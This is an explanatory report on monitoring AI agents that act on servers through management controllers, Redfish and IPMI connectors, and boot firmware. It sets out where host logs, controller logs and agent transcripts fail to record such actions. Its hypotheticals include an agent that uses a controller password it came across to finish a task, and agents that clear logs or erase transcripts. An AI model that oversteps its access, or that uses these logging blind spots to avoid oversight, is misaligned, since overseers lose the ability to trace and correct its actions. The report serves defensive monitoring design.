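# Monitoring AI agents that act through firmware and server management hardware

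## What runs beneath a server's operating system?

A server is a computer that does work for other computers over a network, such as storing files, answering web requests or, in a data centre built for AI, training and running models. Its main processor, memory and operating system do this work and are together called the host. Smaller processors on the same circuit board run their own software. One of them, the management controller, can switch the host off, choose what it starts from and replace some of its firmware, the built-in software that starts or runs a hardware component. Administrators rely on the management controller because their servers may be in another city.

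An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks steps towards a goal and carries them out through tools, such as a command line or web interface. The model reads the result of each step before choosing the next, and a person may approve some of its actions or none. A sub-OS agent is an AI agent that acts on a machine through firmware or management hardware, whether or not the model runs there.

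Such agents are hard to oversee because most server monitoring software runs inside the operating system and records what the operating system exposes. An agent working beneath the operating system can change a machine without leaving a trace where security teams normally look. This is true both of an agent that a company authorises to restart its failed servers and of one that an intruder directs at the same servers with a stolen password. Both are sub-OS agents, and the company needs a record of both.

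### The layers of a server

People usually picture a server's software as a stack, with applications, such as a database or a web server, at the top. An application runs in a restricted processor mode, in which it cannot directly access the disk, the network card or another program's memory. To access any of these, it has to make a request, known as a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel runs in a privileged mode, allocates memory and processor time, and can read or stop any application.

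Cloud providers often add another layer below the kernel, called a hypervisor, which divides one physical machine into several virtual machines. Each virtual machine has its own kernel, which runs as if it had the hardware to itself. The hypervisor can pause or delete a virtual machine, and it can read all of that machine's memory unless the processor encrypts it. Some customers instead rent a whole physical machine, known as bare metal, and their kernel runs directly on the hardware.

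Boot firmware runs before the hypervisor or kernel. On current servers it follows the Unified Extensible Firmware Interface (UEFI), a standard for the connection between hardware and operating systems, though many people still call it BIOS, the name of its predecessor. When the host powers up, the boot firmware prepares memory and devices, finds a boot loader on a disk or on the network, and runs it. If the owner has turned on Secure Boot, the firmware checks the boot loader's digital signature before running it. Whoever controls the boot firmware therefore controls which hypervisor or kernel starts.

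Most of the boot firmware then stops running, but part of it can stay in memory. Intel's specification for server management describes System Management Mode, which Intel processors enter on a highest-priority interrupt. The boot firmware loads the code for this mode, typically into memory that is accessible only while the processor is in that mode. The kernel cannot block the interrupt and normally cannot read the code.

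Each layer described so far controls the ones above it. The management controller is a partial exception because it sits beside the host and acts through the power supply, the reset line and the storage that holds the boot firmware, rather than through the host's processor. The NSA (2023), the US signals intelligence agency, warned that attackers could use the controller to disable Secure Boot and the Trusted Platform Module (a chip that protects keys and records what the machine has loaded), and to manipulate data on attached storage. Intruders have compromised controllers in practice.

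Programmable network cards are a more recent case. NVIDIA's BlueField cards carry their own Arm processors, and a setting determines whether the card acts as an ordinary peripheral or as a separate computer that controls the host's network traffic. According to NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation*, the processors are inactive in NIC (network interface card) mode, and the host has an ordinary network adapter. In DPU (data processing unit) mode, the processors run and control the card's network functions, including a virtual switch that carries all network communication to the host. A zero-trust mode keeps this arrangement and adds restrictions on the host's side.

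A server can contain several processors whose firmware the host's processor cannot reach. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) lists components with such firmware, including management controllers, Intel's Management Engine (a separate processor built into Intel's platforms), storage devices, and some graphics and network cards. The paper presents Bolted, a design that lets customers who rent whole machines inspect the firmware and make sure that the version they want is in place. Bolted protects against tampering with firmware that the host's processor executes, but it does not cover the firmware in these other components. Attestation, a signed report of the firmware that a machine has loaded, can extend to some of them if the hardware supports it.

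### The management controller

The full name of the management controller is the baseboard management controller (BMC). CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, calls BMCs "trusted components" and notes that they work independently of both the operating system and the boot firmware. A BMC has its own processor, memory and firmware. It connects to the network through a dedicated port or by sharing the host's network adapter. It runs on standby power, the small current a server draws whenever it is plugged in, so, as SecurityWeek points out, it works even when the server is shut down.

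Administrators use the BMC mostly for routine work. They switch servers on and off, or reset one that has frozen. They open a remote console, which carries the server's screen, keyboard and mouse over the network, so that they can work on a machine whose operating system no longer starts. They use virtual media to present a file on their own computer to the server as if it were a disc in its drive, and install an operating system from it. They also read sensors and update the firmware of the BMC and the host. The feature list of OpenBMC, an open-source BMC firmware, includes all of these functions, along with minor ones such as controlling indicator lights. According to NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, AI servers such as the company's DGX H100 also rely on BMCs for their operation.

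A controller can also act without a human request. Intel's specification includes Platform Event Filtering, which lets an administrator set rules in advance for how the controller responds to certain kinds of events. The controller can send an alert, reset the host or turn it off, all without help from software on the host.

Oxide's *Chassis Management Responsibility Allocation* explains why the server maker divides the work this way. Oxide gives its service processor (its counterpart to a BMC) full responsibility for cooling. The service processor polls the temperature sensors, adjusts the fans and cuts the main power if it cannot keep the components below their maximum temperature. Oxide puts this outside the host because the hardware needs protection even when the host's operating system has failed. It assigns complex functions to the host wherever possible, partly because the host has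 more memory and more mature tools for observing what software does. This matters for monitoring because engineers have poorer tools for seeing what their own code is doing on the service processor, which is there for when the host cannot be relied on.

Ordinary IT routines tend to miss the BMC. According to NSA and CISA guidance quoted in Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NSA release information sheet to network defenders on protecting BMCs*, owners have to maintain BMC firmware separately from the patching tools that run on the operating system, and most BMCs do not integrate with systems for managing user accounts. A company can therefore patch Linux every week and close the account of everyone who leaves, yet still have outdated firmware and open accounts on each server's BMC.

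### IPMI, Redfish and the two paths to the controller

Management tools need a standard way to send instructions to the controllers in servers from different makers. The older standard is the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI). A management tool sends a short binary message to request, say, a temperature reading or a reset, and the controller returns a success or failure code and any data. The content of a message is the same whether it arrives over the network, over a serial cable or from the host, and only the format around it differs. Version 1.5 added network access and boot options that let an administrator control what the host does at its next start. Version 2.0 added encryption and a text console over the network.

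In June 2020, IPMI's promoters, Intel, Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) and NEC, announced that they planned no further updates to it and encouraged vendors and IT managers to consider a more modern interface, such as Redfish (Intel, 2020). IPMI is still present on working machines, however, and OpenBMC still advertises full compliance with version 2.0.

Redfish comes from DMTF, an industry association for management standards, which issued a new release in April 2026, according to DMTF's *Redfish Schema Bundle Readme* (2026). It works like an ordinary website, in that a tool sends web requests over an encrypted connection and gets back structured text that people can also read. GSI's *RedFish* (2023), a technical note for administrators, outlines how the data is organized. "Systems" covers the logical view of a computer, with its processors and disks, "Chassis" covers the physical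 view, with power and temperature, and "Managers" covers the controller itself, including its network settings and logs. Administrators can also change boot firmware settings remotely through Redfish, since EDK2, a widely used open-source implementation of UEFI, supports this.

Structured text also suits language models. DMTF's Redfish page lists an open-source server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. DMTF describes the server as a natural language interface "designed for agentic applications", so authorised agents already have a purpose-built way to reach this layer.

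A request can reach the controller by two paths. Out-of-band management uses the network. HPE's *The iLO Redfish Host Interface (Virtual NIC)* (iLO is HPE's name for its controllers) explains that even a request from the server that the controller manages leaves through a physical network adapter and comes back in through the controller's external port. In-band management uses an internal connection between the host and its controller. Under DMTF's *Redfish Host Interface Specification* (2023), this can be, for example, a USB network link inside the machine. The internal connection is optional for manufacturers and works without any external network, and both boot firmware and programs in the operating system can use it.

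An administrator of the host does not automatically become an administrator of the controller. DMTF requires the host-side path to support the same kinds of login and privilege checks as the network path, but it also permits a mode without login, which manufacturers may offer as a configurable option. HPE always requires a login on its host-side Redfish path, even from a user with full rights on the operating system. IPMI 2.0 has a related safeguard called Firmware Firewall, which restricts the commands a controller accepts from a given interface. Intel gives the example of a chassis in which several servers share a management connection, and software on one server should not be able to reset another.

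*Modernizing the HPC System Software Stack* (2020), a paper about supercomputer software, goes further and argues that firmware and its settings should be writable only through the controller, with the host given read access or none. Sites could then be reasonably confident that their machines run unmodified firmware, even where users have elevated rights on the host. This is a sensible defence against a compromised host, but not against a person or an agent that holds the controller's own credentials. It also makes those credentials more valuable, because every firmware change would depend on them.

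### Where the logs come from

Much of an operating system's logging happens at the system call, the request that an application makes to the kernel. When a program opens a file, starts another program or connects to a network address, the kernel carries out the request, so it can record which program asked, under which user account, when and with what result. Linux has an audit subsystem that records the calls selected by an administrator's rules, and Windows has comparable event streams. Applications also write their own logs, but a malicious program is unlikely to log its own harmful actions, and the kernel's record does not depend on the program's cooperation.

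Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software builds on these events. A sensor program on the host, often helped by a kernel component, collects new processes, file changes, logins and network connections as the operating system reports them. The product compares them with known attack patterns and the machine's normal behaviour, and sends them to a central service where analysts can search across the whole company. It can also respond, for instance by stopping a process or cutting the host off from the network. Some EDR products can also copy the BMC's firmware for inspection, according to the NSA and CISA guidance. Comparing copies shows whether the firmware changed between inspections, but does not show which instructions the controller received in the meantime.

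The controller records its own history in a separate log, which IPMI calls the System Event Log. It keeps the log in storage that survives a loss of power, so engineers can investigate failures that disable the host's processors. Typical entries record hardware problems such as an overheating component, a failed fan or a voltage out of range. Smaller controllers elsewhere in the chassis can also add entries. An administrator can read the log over the controller's own connection. On the servers that IBM's *Managing OpenBMC-based systems* covers, the tool for communicating with the controller also runs on the host.

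A log of fan and voltage readings does little to show who changed the controller's settings. Redfish is better suited to this. DMTF's *Redfish Release 2025.4* (2026) added standard messages for conditions and configuration changes that concern a manager, which on most servers means the BMC. Once server makers have built these messages into their firmware, the common wording makes it easier to gather events from different makers' machines. But the controller still writes the entries and stores the log, and IPMI includes a function for clearing it. An investigator who wants to know what an agent did through a controller therefore starts with records that the controller itself produced.

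## Why do the operating system's logs miss what the controller does?

The operating system's logs can hold only what the host's kernel observes, and the kernel observes the requests that programs make to it. An instruction sent to the management controller over the network never becomes one of those requests, because the controller checks the login and carries out the instruction without involving the kernel.

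If an administrator logs in to Linux and runs the restart command, a program calls the kernel to shut the machine down, and the audit subsystem can record the program, the account and the time. If the same administrator clicks a reset button on the controller's web page, the controller resets the hardware without a request from any program on the host, so the audit subsystem has nothing to record even when it is working correctly. Stricter audit rules do not help, because they only select among events that reach the kernel.

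What the operating system's logs miss depends on how the agent reaches the controller. A program on the host that uses the internal connection to the controller has to go through the kernel, so the host can record which program opened the connection, although encryption may hide the instruction. If the agent's program runs on a separate management machine, that machine's operating system can record a connection to the controller's address. A defender who finds nothing on the restarted server may therefore find part of the explanation on the management machine.

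### Three failures of logging

Sometimes the operating system's logs contain no record of what the controller did. The controller keeps working while the host is off, when the kernel cannot write anything. Even on a running host, a change to the controller's own network settings produces no event for the kernel to record.

The controller could fill this gap because it is the one place where an instruction can be linked to the account that sent it. DMTF's *Redfish Specification* (2025) requires the controller to check, for every request, that the logged-in user has permission for the operation. But the specification's security chapter, which covers encryption, logins, permissions and accounts, has no clause devoted to audit logging. DMTF's *LogService.v1_9_0*, one of the data definitions that accompany Redfish, does describe an "Operations" log for actions with a significant effect on the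 system, such as resets and firmware updates, and a "Security" log for logins, permissions and access to data. The definition does not guarantee that a particular server writes these logs, so buyers have to find out which entries their own machines produce, preferably on a test machine and before an incident.

In other cases a record exists, but the component being monitored keeps it. A controller has little storage, so its logs are short. Lenovo limits the audit log on some of its servers to 1,024 entries. The example hardware health log in Supermicro's *Log Service* holds 4,096, and new entries overwrite the oldest ones when it is full. If a maintenance tool logged in once a minute and each login produced one entry, it would fill a 1,024-entry log in about 17 hours. If that log also overwrote its oldest entries, an investigator who arrived after a weekend would find mostly the tool's logins.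 Redfish also allows a full log to discard new entries, in which case the investigator would have the old entries but not the recent ones.

Routine log cleanup can also remove evidence. Redfish has an optional setting that deletes log entries about a problem once someone has fixed it. In DMTF's example of a broken fan, the log first records the failure, the fan's removal, the insertion of a new one and the return to normal. Under one version of the setting, the controller then keeps the failure and recovery entries but deletes the removal and insertion entries, which correspond to a person's actions. The remaining entries are enough for an engineer who wants to know whether the fan works, but an investigator loses the evidence that someone opened the machine.

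Redfish, like IPMI, lets an administrator clear the whole log, and anyone who controls the firmware can choose what the controller logs. Most controller logs are probably accurate, because most controllers run the firmware their makers shipped. But a false log can look the same as an accurate one, so the reader needs evidence from outside the controller to tell them apart.

The host's log can also show an event without showing what or who caused it. After an abrupt restart, it typically contains the new start and perhaps a note that the previous session did not end cleanly. A power cut, a crash, a technician pressing the power button and an instruction to the controller can all leave much the same entries, so a security team can't tell from this log alone whether the restart was deliberate.

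The controller's log may identify the account behind an action. DMTF's *LogEntry.v1_20_0*, which sets the format of a single entry, includes a username field and recommends it for audit entries that result from a user's action. The field is optional, though, and an entry can be valid with little more than a type, an identifier and a name. Several people and programs may also share an account. In 2013 the security writer Schneier, in *The Eavesdropping System in Your Computer*, quoted the researcher Dan Farmer as saying that companies typically had one or two reusable controller passwords for each group of servers, which might contain thousands or even hundreds of thousands of machines. Where companies still do this, the same username in the log can stand for an engineer, a script, an AI agent or an intruder.

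The NSA and CISA guidance of 2023, as Industrial Cyber quotes it, recommends giving administrators unique accounts on controllers that support this. Companies would benefit from giving each agent its own account too. This would separate the agent's logins from those of the engineers who supervise it, though it would not expose a stolen password.

These failures need different remedies. If no record exists, the company needs something else to record the activity. If the controller keeps the only record, the company has to copy the entries to another machine soon after the controller writes them. If the records don't show the cause, someone has to match several of them against one another, as in the following example.

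### An authorised agent reinstalls a server

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to maintain its servers. The agent runs on a management machine, and a connector turns the model's tool calls into Redfish requests. One night a server's operating system stops working properly, and the engineer on duty approves a reinstallation.

The agent logs in to the server's controller and checks the hardware's condition to rule out a broken part. It tells the controller to make an installation image available to the host and restart the host from it. The installer replaces the operating system on the disk, and the host restarts from the new one. The agent then checks that the server responds, and logs out. This is a normal use of the hardware, and *Modernizing the HPC System Software Stack* recommends a similar arrangement for supercomputers, in which the controller shares storage with the host so that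 a site can prepare a new operating system image without going through the host. The paper recommends this for security, because it keeps the site's credentials away from users of the host, even those with elevated rights.

The next morning, a colleague who doesn't know about the approval notices that the server was unreachable for half an hour. To find out why, the colleague can look in four places.

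| Where to look | What it would hold | What it would leave open | Who keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host log | The old system's last entries, if the company copied them elsewhere before the reinstallation, and the new system's first start | Who ordered the restart, and why | The host, and a central log service if there is one |
| Controller's log | Depending on the model, a login by the agent's account, the restart and the connection of the installation image, with times | Which person or program used the account, and what the installer wrote to the disk | The controller |
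| Management network | A connection from the agent's machine to the controller, with its time, length and volume, and probably the transfer of a large image | The instructions themselves, which encryption hides | Network equipment or a separate recorder |
| Agent's tool-call record | The task, the engineer's approval, each tool call with its settings, and the replies | Whether the replies were true, and whether anyone else used the same account | The system that runs the agent |

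The host log is the least likely source to explain this event, although it is the natural place to start. The reinstallation overwrites the disk that held the old log, so any entries the host had not yet sent elsewhere are lost, even if no one intended to destroy them. The endpoint detection service may help a little, because it can show when the server's sensor stopped reporting and when a new one appeared, and therefore how long the outage lasted, but not what caused it.

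For a company's own agent, the tool-call record is the better starting point because it is the only one of the four that contains the purpose. The colleague can then check it against the other three. The controller's log should contain a restart within seconds of the tool call that requested it. The network record should contain a connection from the agent's machine at that time and, ideally, none from anywhere else. The host should now run the operating system version the engineer approved.

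Mismatches between the records deserve more attention than matches. If the controller recorded a restart but the agent's record has no request for one, someone else may have used the account, or the agent's record may be incomplete. If the agent requested a restart but the host never went down, the request may have failed, or the controller may have wrongly reported success. Small differences in time are usually harmless. The controller's log service has its own date, time and time zone settings, which may not match the host's, and a Redfish entry can give one time for the event and another for when the entry was created. A company has to keep these clocks synchronized before it needs to compare records.

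Gaps in the controller's log can also be visible, because the Redfish entry format has optional fields for the number of overflow errors after an entry and the times of the first and last errors. If the manufacturer has implemented these fields, an investigator can at least tell whether a period has no entries because there was nothing to record or because the log overflowed.

If an intruder rather than the maintenance agent had caused the restart, the company would not have the tool-call record, because it would be on the intruder's own system. The controller's log might contain the same account name and restart as before. The sign of an intruder would be that no engineer had approved the restart and none of the company's agents had requested it. The company can notice this only if it keeps complete records of its authorised work.

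### How much can endpoint tools see?

Security writers often say that endpoint tools cannot see the controller. The strongest support for this is the NSA and CISA guidance. In Industrial Cyber's account, it lists endpoint detection software, intrusion detection systems, anti-malware suites, kernel security features, virtualisation and attestation through the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), and calls them all "ineffective at mitigating a compromised BMC". SecurityWeek reported the same passage as a warning that an attacker could act without these tools detecting it. However, a tool that cannot mitigate a compromise may still detect it. The guidance also recommends inspecting the controller's firmware on a schedule, and some endpoint tools can copy that firmware.

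Endpoint tools have a partial view of the controller's activity. They can observe its effects on the host, such as a restart, and programs on the host that contact it over the internal connection. They cannot observe an instruction that arrives over the management network. InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise*, a news article from August 2026, warns that endpoint and host-based monitoring may have "little visibility" into what happens beneath the operating system if an attacker compromises the controller.

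A copy of the firmware does not close this gap, because it records the firmware's state at only one moment. Suppose a tool copies the firmware on the first day of every month. Between the March and April copies, the maintenance agent restarts the server six times and reinstalls its operating system once. The two copies are identical, and the tool correctly reports no change, because restarting a host is a normal function of the firmware and does not require changing it.

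Comparing firmware copies is still valuable against the main threat the guidance addresses, an intruder who alters the controller's firmware. Such an intruder may keep access even after the owner reinstalls the operating system, as InfoQ notes, and the comparison is one of the few ways for the owner to notice. However, two matching copies show only that the firmware was the same on both dates, not that it never changed in between. If the tool gets its copy by asking the controller, the copy is only as reliable as the controller, as is the log. A tool that reads the storage chip by another route is more reliable. The guidance also warns that a TPM in the server does not guarantee that anything collects integrity data about the controller, so owners have to check what their tools cover.

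Venkataramani and Rekhi (2026) propose moving the monitoring below the operating system. Their white paper from the US standards institute NIST, *Firmware-Based Monitoring for Bus-Based Computer Systems*, suggests adding monitoring units to the firmware of components that share a bus, the connection over which they exchange data. The units would compare their findings and agree on which component is compromised, so the result would not depend on a single component's report. This monitoring would run closer to the events than a monthly copy does, but it aims to find compromised components, not harmful instructions that an authorised account gives to a healthy controller.

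Records of controller activity have improved since Farmer called it "essentially invisible" to anyone without a good hardware hacker or full control of the controller's own operating system. Even then, this was not true of every make. A reader of Schneier's post replied that HP's controllers logged successful and attempted logins, with the username and network address. Redfish has since added the username field and the standard messages for configuration changes.

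### Why the agent's transcript is not enough

An AI agent can leave a readable transcript of the task, the model's stated reasons, every tool call and every reply, which human administrators rarely do. An investigator could read it to learn what the agent did, but the transcript may not be enough on its own.

However, the transcript has to be stored on a disk in some server, and that server probably has its own management controller. An attacker could use that controller to alter the stored data, as the NSA warned. If the maintenance agent has an account on every controller in the building, it has one on the controller of the server that stores its transcripts. Making the transcript files read-only gives little protection, because only the operating system enforces file permissions. Disk encryption would make it hard to rewrite an entry convincingly but would not prevent the loss of the whole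 disk.

This matters even if the agent is not trying to hide anything. In the example above, the agent could get one server name wrong and reinstall the log server. This would destroy the record of its own mistake, and the company would have trouble telling the accident from a deliberate act. Evidence is useful in a dispute only if the party under suspicion could not have altered it.

Transcripts can also be incomplete, because they record only what passes between the model and its tools. If a tool call starts a maintenance script, the transcript may contain one line for the script and nothing about the many requests it sends to controllers. A reply such as "restart successful" is a copy of the controller's own report, so it doesn't independently confirm the restart. The model's output also depends on the hardware it runs on. *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers,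 research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports on research in which tampering with that hardware led chatbots to give faulty and dangerous answers.

A company can fix the storage problem with fairly ordinary means. The agent's system can send each entry, as it occurs, to a machine where the agent has no account on either the operating system or the controller. A tamper-evident log, which makes later changes detectable, adds a further safeguard. Redfish also lets the company limit the agent's rights on the servers the agent maintains. DMTF defines a standard Operator role that can configure a server's components but, unlike the Administrator role, can't manage user accounts or the controller itself. An agent with the Operator role can still take harmful actions, and if it maintains the log server, it could use the same account to repair the server or destroy the log. The company therefore needs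 a different maintainer for the log server.

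## How do AI agents come to act at this layer?

The maintenance agent in the reinstallation example had an engineer's approval, a login to the controller and a connector to send its requests. An agent can also act at this layer if a vendor puts an AI model inside the management chip, or if the agent reaches a controller without permission. The evidence is strongest for connectors, because several are open source and anyone can check what they let a model do. For AI inside the chip, most of the evidence comes from one vendor. The evidence on unauthorised agents is indirect and concerns what models can do with firmware.

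### Connectors for models that run elsewhere

A connector gives a model a list of tools, each with a name, a short description and the inputs it needs. When the model picks a tool, the connector logs in to the controller with a username and password from its own settings, sends the request and returns the reply as text. The model doesn't have to see the password. The connector's tools and the rights of the account it logs in with determine what the model can do this way.

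Nokia, the Finnish network equipment company, publishes a connector that only reads data. According to Glama's *Redfish MCP Server*, an entry in a directory of connectors, a model can use it to list the servers an administrator has configured, review others the connector has found on the network, and retrieve data from a server's controller. The connector does not search for other servers by default, and it sends no login to a server it finds until an administrator adds that server to its settings. Stacklok's *mcp-redfish*, an entry in another directory that appears to describe the same connector, suggests asking it whether a server is healthy or what hardware the server contains.

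The retrieval tool accepts the address of any Redfish resource, so a model with a sufficiently privileged account could still collect firmware versions, network settings, account names and logs just by reading. An administrator or an intruder could use the firmware versions to find servers that need an update.

A different connector with the same name gives a model much more control. *Redfish MCP Server*, by its developer carlosedp, describes nine tools, including ones that switch a server on or off, manage the controller's user accounts and clear its event logs. Glama's *cimc-mcp* describes a connector that uses Cisco's own interface, instead of Redfish, to reach the management controller in Cisco's rack servers. Its 16 tools let a model restart the server, change boot firmware settings and turn the remote text console on or off.

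| | Nokia | carlosedp | cimc-mcp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware and health data | Read | Read | Read |
| Power | No control | On, off, restart | On, off, restart |
| Boot firmware settings | Read, if the account allows | No dedicated tool | Read and change |
| Event logs | Read, if the account allows | Read and clear | Read |
| Controller's user accounts | Read, if the account allows | Manage | No dedicated tool |
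| Confirmation | No tool makes changes | None described | For power and boot firmware changes |
| Login to the controller | One per server, or a shared default | One configured login | One stored login |

These connectors show that a model can operate a management controller with software that anyone can download, but they give little indication of how many companies use them on working servers. Glama lists the security and quality of carlosedp's connector as untested, and cimc-mcp's developer reports testing it on a single Cisco model. Nokia's project includes tests against a simulated Redfish service.

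Counting connectors would not settle the question either, because an agent may not need one. Many agents can use a command line, and one that also has a controller's password and a route to the management network can run the same tools that engineers use. The company would then have no connector to limit the agent's choices, and its best record of the instructions would be the agent's own transcript.

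### Who is responsible for what an agent does?

Suppose two engineers share the one login in carlosedp's connector. One asks an agent to check a server's temperatures. Later, the other asks an agent to restart a server, and the agent restarts the wrong one. If the controller logs these actions, both appear under the same username. To work out who was responsible, the company has to know which engineer made the request, which agent chose the tool call, whether anyone approved it, and whether another program could have used the login.

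Shared credentials make this harder. The Cisco connector keeps its login session open by renewing it before a ten-minute limit, so the controller's login records may not show where one task ends and the next begins. Nokia's connector accepts a different login for each server, which limits the damage if one login leaks, but everyone using the same copy of the connector shares those logins.

Nokia's connector partly remedies this by requiring callers who reach it over a network to prove their identity, unless an administrator has turned the requirement off. Glama describes the requirement as a change from earlier releases and warns that without it, any client that can reach the connector can use its tools. With the requirement on, the connector can tell callers apart, but the controller still receives the stored login. To link a request to a caller, a company therefore has to log the caller's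 identity at the connector or run a separate copy of the connector for each agent, each with its own account on the controller.

The account's permissions matter as much as the connector's tools. Suppose an administrator sets up Nokia's read-only connector with a password that has full rights on the controller. The model cannot restart a server through the connector, but if the agent can also read the connector's settings files, it could find the password and use it to restart the server directly. After an unexplained restart, the company could not rule the agent out just because its connector was read-only. It could do so with more confidence if the account had only Redfish's standard read-only role, because the controller would then reject any restart request from that account. Stacklok makes a related point, describing the connector as respecting the permissions that the controller exposes.

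A confirmation prompt can show that someone authorised an action only if a person answers it. In some designs, the program that runs the model shows the request to a person and waits for an answer. In others, the tool refuses to act until the request contains a confirmation value, which the model can fill in itself. The second design may stop a careless call, but it doesn't require a person's approval. The words "confirmation required" in the description of the Cisco connector's power tool could fit either design, so a company should test which one the tool uses before treating a confirmation as evidence of approval.

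Even a human approval can be weak evidence that someone authorised a specific action. Some programs let a user approve a tool once for a whole session, so approving the first restart also covers the tenth. A prompt may also show the tool's name without making clear which server it will affect. An engineer who approved a request after seeing the action and the server's name clearly authorised it. If the engineer asked only for a temperature reading and the agent restarted the server, more of the responsibility lies with whoever gave a monitoring agent an account that could restart servers.

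Connectors that can manage logs and accounts can also make an agent's actions harder to trace. If an engineer asks an agent to deal with a warning that a log is full, the agent might clear the log and erase the record of its own earlier work without intending to hide it. If the agent creates a new account, actions under that username are harder to link to the agent. A maintenance agent rarely needs to clear logs or create accounts, so a company can usually withhold both permissions from the agent's account without making the agent less useful.

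The connectors also differ in whether they verify the controller's identity. Nokia's checks the controller's security certificate by default. The other two have this check turned off by default, and carlosedp explains that controllers commonly use certificates that no outside authority has signed. Without the check, another machine on the management network could answer in the controller's place. The agent's transcript would then contain a false reply that looked genuine, which is another reason to compare the transcript with records from other sources.

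### AI inside the management chip

Axiado, a chip company in California, makes a chip that combines a management controller, hardware for running AI models and a root of trust, the component where checks of all other components start. In 2025 the company demonstrated what it called "autonomous AI agents". If such an agent ran entirely on the chip, it could act on the server without a connector or a network login.

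ServerNews' *Модули безопасности Axiado войдут в состав серверной платформы Arm AGI* (2026), a Russian news report from October, covers an agreement to build Axiado's control modules into a server platform that the processor designer Arm calls AGI. The report's explanation is that new AI servers need a different approach to management and protection, with root-of-trust functions at a lower level than the main processor.

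This is a reason to want such a chip, and the agreement suggests that Arm finds it persuasive, but neither shows how well the AI works. A vendor's demonstration is also limited evidence, because the vendor chooses the conditions. To judge whether the AI catches attacks, a buyer would need detection and false-alarm rates from tests that someone else designed, ideally with attacks the vendor had not seen.

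Buyers also need to know what the vendor means by an agent. Much of the AI that suits a management chip is anomaly detection. A small model learns the normal pattern of a server's measurements, such as power use and temperature rising together under load, and scores how unusual each new set of readings is. If the score passes a threshold, a fixed rule sends an alert or cuts off a component. Such a system can be autonomous in the sense that nobody approves each action, but it picks from a short list that engineers wrote in advance. IPMI controllers could already reset a host on their own under an administrator's rules. An anomaly detector changes how the controller decides that something is wrong, but the possible responses stay much the same.

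A language-model agent has far more freedom. It can read a log entry, guess at the fault, request more data, try a repair and change its plan if the repair fails. Engineers cannot list in advance every sequence of actions it might take. The term "sub-OS agent" covers this kind of system but not a detector that only scores measurements, whatever its vendor calls it.

Limited memory is one obstacle to running a language model on the controller. A model with 8 billion parameters, the learned numbers that determine its output, needs about 4 gigabytes even at 4 bits per parameter, plus working memory. A controller with 1 or 2 gigabytes could not hold it. A smaller model might fit but would probably handle unfamiliar faults less well. The controller could also send its questions to a larger model elsewhere, but then the AI would no longer run wholly inside the controller, and the traffic between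 them could also be recorded. A buyer told that a controller contains AI agents should therefore ask which model makes the decisions and where it runs.

Even a simple detector can cause harm if it acts without approval. Suppose a detector checks a server's readings once a second and raises a false alarm once in every million checks. A single server would have a false alarm about every 12 days, which is easily tolerable, but a company with 10,000 servers would have about 864 a day. Staff might start to ignore the alarms if they only produced alerts, and if each one reset the host, the detector would become a major cause of outages.

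On-chip AI would also leave different evidence. When a model elsewhere uses a connector, separate equipment can record its connection over the management network. A model inside the chip could reset the host without sending anything over a network, so outsiders would see only the restart unless the chip sent out a record of the readings, the decision and the action. The chip would then be reporting on itself, which raises the separate question of whether a monitor should share a chip with what it monitors.

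### Agents that act without permission

Unauthorised use could start with an intruder who instructs an agent to break into a controller with a stolen password or through a firmware flaw. It could also start with a company's own agent, for instance if the agent found a controller's password during other work and used it to finish a task. In both cases, the agent would need enough skill to work with firmware or management interfaces.

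The clearest recent evidence of AI models' skill with firmware comes from EDK II, the open-source code that most hardware makers use to build boot firmware. *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that AI models at the two companies independently found a critical flaw in it (CVE-2026-97631). The flaw is in code that lets a machine load its operating system over a network, which is common when companies set up or reinstall many servers at once. An attacker who can reach a machine during this step can stop it from starting. An attacker who also knows the machine's exact firmware version could run code before the operating system loads, when no endpoint sensor is running. In a laboratory test, Google's researchers used the flaw to start an unsigned operating system with Secure Boot still on.

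Google's security team found the flaw with a review system built on its Gemini models. The system cross-checks possible flaws, removes duplicates and tests whether the faulty code is reachable before an engineer looks at the result. Anthropic used an unreleased research model, which worked from the source code alone. *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company both found the flaw and helped to patch it. According to The Hacker News, the model also wrote a fix, tests and rules for detecting attacks, and Anthropic's researchers verified this work before the fix went to the maintainers.

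Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware*, reports that maintainers revised the code four times without finding the flaw, and that security auditors and automated testing also missed it. The discovery is therefore good evidence that current models can understand firmware at an expert level. However, the package containing the flaw had lacked a designated maintainer since mid-2023, and researchers had already disclosed nine other flaws in it in January 2024. Models may find fewer serious errors in firmware that has had steadier attention.

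Fixing the flaw has taken longer than finding it. TianoCore, which maintains EDK II, accepted the fix in October, but each server maker then has to build and test its own firmware. AIAIAI.FYI's *Google and Anthropic AI models find 18-year-old EDK II flaw* (2026) gives the dates of HPE's corrected versions.

| Date | Step | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 2008 | The faulty code enters EDK II | The Hacker News |
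| May 2026 | Google's review system finds the flaw | The Hacker News |
| Early September 2026 | Anthropic's model finds it | The Hacker News |
| 15 October 2026 | TianoCore adds the fix to the source code | AIAIAI.FYI |
| 22 October 2026 | TianoCore publishes its advisory, with a severity of 9.5 out of 10 | The Hacker News |
| 11 to 13 November 2026 | Dates of HPE's corrected boot firmware | AIAIAI.FYI |
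| 30 November 2026 | Anthropic publishes its account and warns that fixes could take months to reach machines | Anthropic |

The fix therefore reached the source code about five months after Google discovered the flaw, and HPE's corrected firmware followed about four weeks later. A server remains exposed until its owner installs the new version. Faisal lists AMI, Insyde, AMD, Intel, Dell and Supermicro among the companies working with Anthropic on the rollout, and notes that operators must also schedule restarts for machines meant to stay online. ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026), published on 2 December, says that no real attacks using the flaw had been reported, although exploit code was already public. Owners who reinstall servers over the network have the most reason to update soon.

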